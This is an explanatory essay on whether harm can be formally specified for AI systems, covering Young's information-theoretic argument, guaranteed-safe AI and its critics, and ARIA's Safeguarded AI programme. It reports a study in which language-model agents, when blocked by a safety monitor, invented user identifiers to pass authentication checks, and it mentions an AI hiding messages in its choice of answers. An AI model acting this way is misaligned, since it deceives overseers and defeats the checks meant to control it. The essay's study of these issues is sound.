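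Learning a reward function from human behaviour is also difficult because different functions can explain the same behaviour, and more data does not always settle which is right. A driver who always slows down near schools may care about children or about speeding fines, and watching the driver only near schools with speed cameras would never show which. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most data sources leave this kind of ambiguity even with infinite data, and that the learned functions are usually hard to interpret. They suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them. Requiring a system to satisfy every plausible specification would be safer, but would also forbid more actions.

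Conservative rules deliberately forbid more than harm, so obeying one is sufficient for safety but not necessary. One example requires that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world. This might suit a system that only proves theorems, but an adviser that met the requirement would have no reason to advise well, because advice is supposed to influence people.

Refusing to answer isn't always safe, because under the causal definition, failing to act can cause harm. If someone asks what to do about a suspected overdose and the default is that they get competent emergency advice, a chatbot that refuses may harm them. So a conservative rule works best where doing nothing is acceptable, as with a machine that can simply stop.

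### Is every specification of harm incomplete?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues from information theory that nobody can ever specify harm completely. Take a case at random, and let O be whether it is really harmful and I the information about it in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures the uncertainty about O in bits. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that if harm is defined outside the specification, then

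I(O; I) < H(O).

According to the proof sketch, O is external and so contains information missing from I, which means O cannot be determined from I. A short later paper, Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), adds the assumption that H(O) > 0, meaning that O is uncertain. It also uses the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing data cannot add information about its source.

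The theorem does not follow from these assumptions. Suppose a bath is harmful exactly when the water is above 50 °C. Harm then depends on the water and not on any specification, but the rule "above 50 °C" captures it completely, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. The data processing inequality gives only "less than or equal to". A strict inequality requires assuming that the specification leaves something out, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove.

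A weaker version of the theorem holds. If people who know all the facts of a case still disagree about whether it is harmful, no rule based on those facts can predict every judgement. Young proposes measuring H(O) through this kind of disagreement, for instance over 1,000 medical triage scenarios. This is a useful way to measure how vague "harm" is, but vagueness is a narrower problem than the theorem suggests.

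Incompleteness also doesn't rule out a conservative rule, because the rule doesn't have to match harm exactly. Suppose 10% of cases are harmful. Rule A forbids 30% of cases, including all the harmful ones. Rule B forbids 90% of the harmful cases and no others. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of alignment, with lower values meaning more danger. Rule A scores 0.41 and Rule B scores 0.83, although only Rule B lets any harm through. False alarms lower the ratio as well as missed harms, but missed harms matter more for safety.

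A conservative rule still needs some assurance that it covers every harmful case. Where people disagree about what is harmful, the rule has to forbid whatever any of them might reasonably object to, and in an open-ended setting that may leave little for the system to do. Young's own alternative is itself conservative. It sets hardware limits on a robot's speed, force and reach that hold whatever its software does. Engineers can specify these limits without defining harm, but they would not prevent harm from a chatbot's advice.

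*What is Harm?* also criticises Seshia and colleagues for an approach that "assumes harm can be fully formalized". Their paper does not support this, since they turned to system-level requirements because they doubted that engineers could specify every learned component. They claimed only that such requirements are easier to write in many if not most cases. A fairer criticism is that they say little about harms that no such requirement captures. Young's later paper does not repeat the original criticism and cites their work among the methods that could help design hardware limits.

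### Specifications for language-model agents

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, make the problem more urgent because they can take irreversible actions in many domains. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in such agents, and found that specification is the bottleneck. Writing formal rules takes expert effort, so many researchers have language models translate them from ordinary language. On one benchmark of planning problems, GPT-4o produced formally valid descriptions 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may do much better.

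A wrong translation is worse than a failed one, because the verifier can still accept it. Dantas and colleagues warn that a model checker (a program that searches all of a model's possible behaviours for violations) may report no violation for an unsafe plan. In an unfamiliar domain, there may also be no independent correct answer to compare the translation with.

A correct formula covers only what someone thought to write down. In a study of customer-service agents, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, the agents often invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. Dantas and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law. They rate the evidence as very weak because it comes from a single study of two fairly small models.

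Dantas and colleagues also compared seven verification and enforcement systems for agents. Most had rules about which tools an agent may use and in what order. These rules do not require an account number to be genuine, so an agent could invent one and still satisfy them. Six of the systems did not address false credentials, and the seventh addressed them only partly. They propose a monitor that checks each identifier against a list of real ones, which none of the seven systems had.

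## How verification researchers have received guaranteed-safe AI

Builders of aircraft and nuclear power plants have to show that their designs are safe. In May 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed holding developers of sufficiently dangerous AI to a similar standard. Their family of proposals, guaranteed-safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model serves as E, and the safety specification is Φ. The AI system's outputs have to pass the verifier before they can affect the world.

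Several of the paper's seventeen authors are verification researchers. Sanjit Seshia was one of its eight main authors. The other contributors included Halpern, Wing, Clark Barrett of Stanford, who develops automated reasoning tools, and Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who works on provably safe control software. Some main authors came from other fields, such as the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark.

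For proponents of guaranteed-safe AI, the strongest guarantee is a proof that the system never violates the specification in the world model. They also accept a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a limit with more computation.

### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The examples below apply their scale to a medical chatbot.

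| Level | Kind of specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Developers rely on training alone |
| 1 | Human judges evaluate the system | Doctors rate a sample of replies |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Another model applies the rule "give no harmful advice" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | No reply recommends more than the maximum dose on a label |
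| 4 | Logic that uses neural networks for human concepts | G ¬harmful(reply), where a network decides what is harmful |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI writes and people audit | AI drafts rules for thousands of drugs and pharmacists check them all |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Experts formalise every way in which advice could injure a patient |
| 7 | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | The rules also settle when euthanasia is harmful |

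The distance requirement for cars is at level 3, where engineers have plenty of experience. Dalrymple and colleagues note that writing specifications is routine for automated controllers. They concede that it gets harder as systems become more general and operate in more open settings, and they recommend Seshia's system-level approach where it applies.

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI give examples that quickly become harder to specify. For a self-driving car, they propose a rulebook, which engineers know how to write. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and for an AI that designs climate interventions, it is a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem. These last two are goals in ordinary language, and most of the work of specifying them is turning them into formulas.

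Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI argue that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, or at least of what it should optimise. They also expect better AI to help with writing specifications, for instance by suggesting them or by finding cases on which two candidate specifications disagree. Both points are reasonable, although a gap in a specification does more damage if people treat the proof as a reason to stop looking for problems.

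### Does a world model only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a Python testing library. Users state a property their program should always have, and the library searches for inputs that violate it. Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, but he turned down an offer to co-author it because he disagreed with many of its central claims.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a proof relative to a world model has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent this effort on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

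Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies that the model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact, an idea known as conservative over-approximation. For example, a model might give only an upper bound of 50 degrees for a temperature. That bound can be correct, and enough for a safety proof, even if nobody can predict the temperature itself. She adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

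An over-approximation also has to be tight enough to prove something useful, and the traffic model in which any driver may ram the car is too loose for that. The 2024 paper suggests modelling each human as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. If the set leaves out ramming, engineers can prove more, but the proof no longer covers drivers who ram the car.

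Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can find models that are both sound and tight enough to be useful. Ammann's reply is convincing for temperatures, since physics limits how fast things heat up, but less convincing for people. She also cites a table-tennis robot whose designers approximated the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs. The robot beats most human players, but as she points out, the approximation has no certified limit on its error.

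### What an imperfect model does to a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the world model. Suppose a system provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the system meets the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Chance of error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
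|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.0001 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| ε = 0.000001 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

If each step takes a second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours. So a model that is wrong on one step in 10,000 supports a good guarantee for a couple of minutes but a poor one for an afternoon. The true probability of staying safe may be higher, because a system can stay safe even when its model is wrong.

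The formula needs a value for ε, which no proof can supply. People have to estimate it from experience, and the estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, as with the million miles of safe driving. The formula also assumes that the chance of error stays at or below ε regardless of how the earlier steps went. It gives the probability that the system meets Φ, so it doesn't account for harms that Φ leaves out.

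One remedy is to run the system briefly and verify it again before it continues. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier looks only a few steps ahead and checks only that a simpler backup controller could still return the system to safety. This makes each proof much easier. But a hundred periods of 100 steps still add up to 10,000 steps, so the total risk falls only if engineers or a runtime monitor catch the model's errors along the way.

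Hatfield-Dodds likes runtime monitors but thinks they would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This criticism seems too harsh, though the name "guaranteed safe" does invite it, because the proposed guarantee of safety is only relative to a model, and a monitor can detect when the model is wrong.

### Checking the output instead of the network

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that neural networks are too large to verify. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating its floating-point numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the mathematics, but he says the conclusions would then be irrelevant because rounding errors cause bugs.

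Steve Omohundro, another co-author, agrees that verifying today's large networks directly is unlikely to be practical. He proposes leaving the network's computation unrestricted but requiring it to produce both a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification. A small, simple program acts as a gatekeeper, checking the proof and blocking the solution if the proof fails. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so the size of the network no longer matters.

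This is a good answer to the argument about size, but it makes the specification even more important. A gatekeeper that checks only the maximum dose of each product would still let through the double dose of paracetamol. An AI system could also hide a message in its choice among several acceptable answers. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so the system can only give that answer or decline, a choice that conveys at most one bit. That could work for some mathematical problems, but there is rarely only one correct way to advise a patient.

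Another objection is that people will keep using systems that lack proofs. Hatfield-Dodds expects this because he thinks conventional software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making general AI safe.

### From harmless DNA to an approved list

The sharpest dispute about specifying harm was over machines that make DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 that such machines should come with safety proofs. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each DNA sequence is safe for humans, which he said would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't yet know what all the DNA in the human body does.

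Omohundro replied that they had meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the machine cannot make anything else. The specification is then short:

G (the machine makes x → x is on the approved list)

This formula has no term for harm. The board decides what is harmful, using whatever evidence and judgement it has, and the proof ensures that the machine obeys the board. The rule is conservative because it also blocks harmless sequences that nobody has approved yet, and it is only as good as the board's decisions.

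The 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues contains both versions of the idea. It mentions machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which would require only a list of those pathogens. It also describes an AI system that verifies whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a conservative limit, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies to the second version. He also asks how one would write a specification that blocks dangerous outcomes in a biology laboratory without blocking valuable research.

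Andrew Dickson, another critic, points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification on the landing software, but they proved only that the program would run as designed, not that the rover would land safely. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so removing every bug would still leave about four fifths of it.

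Dickson also says that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating an entire human body, which is far beyond current science. The proposal doesn't need this, because a conservative model doesn't have to predict exactly what happens. His question about the machines themselves is harder to answer. How can someone buying a DNA machine know that a valid proof describes the machine in front of them? The wiring could differ from the design, or someone could have added a back door.

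### Chatbots and power grids

Ammann doesn't consider guaranteed-safe AI a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that specifying safety formally seems intractable. She recommends it for problems that scientists understand well, such as managing power grids and supply chains. For these problems, engineers can write rules for the specific context instead of formalising everything people care about. For a grid, one rule might require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz.

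This makes the proposal more credible but also much narrower. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that it is feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees to argue that it is important. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage, and that protecting critical infrastructure would limit the damage people or AI systems could do. That would be valuable, but it would not cover the harm AI can do by talking to people, such as giving bad medical advice or manipulating them.

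### The bet on an unpickable lock

In 2024 Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, also a co-author, discussed projects that could test these ideas. One was a mechanical lock that could be proven impossible to pick. A lock is far simpler than an AI system, and Hatfield-Dodds thought it such a good test that he offered to bet against it. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified lock design whose proof rules out mechanical picking, and at least three working copies exist. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and attackers get to see it in advance. If such a lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, the bet is a draw and both give half their stakes to charity.

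Even for lock picking, people had trouble with the specification. When they discussed the bet's terms, someone asked whether using a custom-built device that works unlike any traditional lockpick would count as picking. Presumably it should, and using a robot arm to take the key from the owner's pocket shouldn't. Another participant thought finding a solid definition of "pick" was a large part of the challenge, so it made no sense to demand one before the bet. The two sides agreed to let an arbiter settle disputes.

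Omohundro thinks a security claim only holds relative to a class of attackers, which designers have to specify. He would separate the part of a lock that senses the key from the part that checks it, so that an attacker at the keyhole can't learn anything about the right key. This might make the lock's security easier to prove, but designers would still have to decide which attacks to include.

Goldhaber did not concede the bet, but he later put his chances of winning below 10% because no suitable project had started in the previous six months. If he loses for that reason, the bet will not show whether the lock could have been built.

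### A turn towards cybersecurity

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has put £59 million into a related programme, Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple started it and Ammann now directs it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

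ARIA has since cancelled an £18 million effort to develop specialised AI for the programme and moved the money into tools that help AI agents write models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

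ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for applications in physical systems and now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA asks applicants to state which attacks and assumptions their proofs cover, and has a separate team attack each verified system. This approach is close to the mixture of proof and testing that Hatfield-Dodds favours.

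Security is a sensible place to start because formal verification has a good track record there. In an earlier American military research programme, testers spent a long time attacking systems with formally verified components, including a helicopter that carries people. Ammann reports that the components held up. Larger systems took far more work to verify, but AI may change that. Security requirements are also easier to specify than harm. A firewall, for example, should let through only the traffic that its rules allow.

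Hatfield-Dodds would welcome more secure software but doesn't regard it as an agenda for AI safety. The two overlap somewhat, because thieves could misuse a stolen model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, proposes using formally verified components in data centres to protect trained models from the most capable states. These components would make a model harder to steal, but they wouldn't stop it from giving harmful advice to its legitimate users.

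Ammann writes that as AI takes over proof search, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to audit these carefully. ARIA is therefore funding tools that draw out what people want and look for edge cases and hidden assumptions. The open challenges listed in her thesis also include Dickson's problem of how an outsider can tell that a proof describes the system actually in use.

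The thesis still doesn't define harm. One kind of specification it mentions limits how much a system may raise the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. For a grid controller, that might mean adding no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a blackout. A controller that does nothing would meet this limit, so engineers would need a separate requirement that the controller do its job.

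Interest in formal methods for AI extends beyond this programme. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) says they could provide "guaranteed boundaries" for AI in national security and critical infrastructure. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) proposes that researchers on human-AI interaction work out which guarantees people want in each setting, and that formal methods researchers build the tools to verify them. Verification researchers would then not have to define harm themselves, but they would still need the guarantees stated in a form that a verifier can check.
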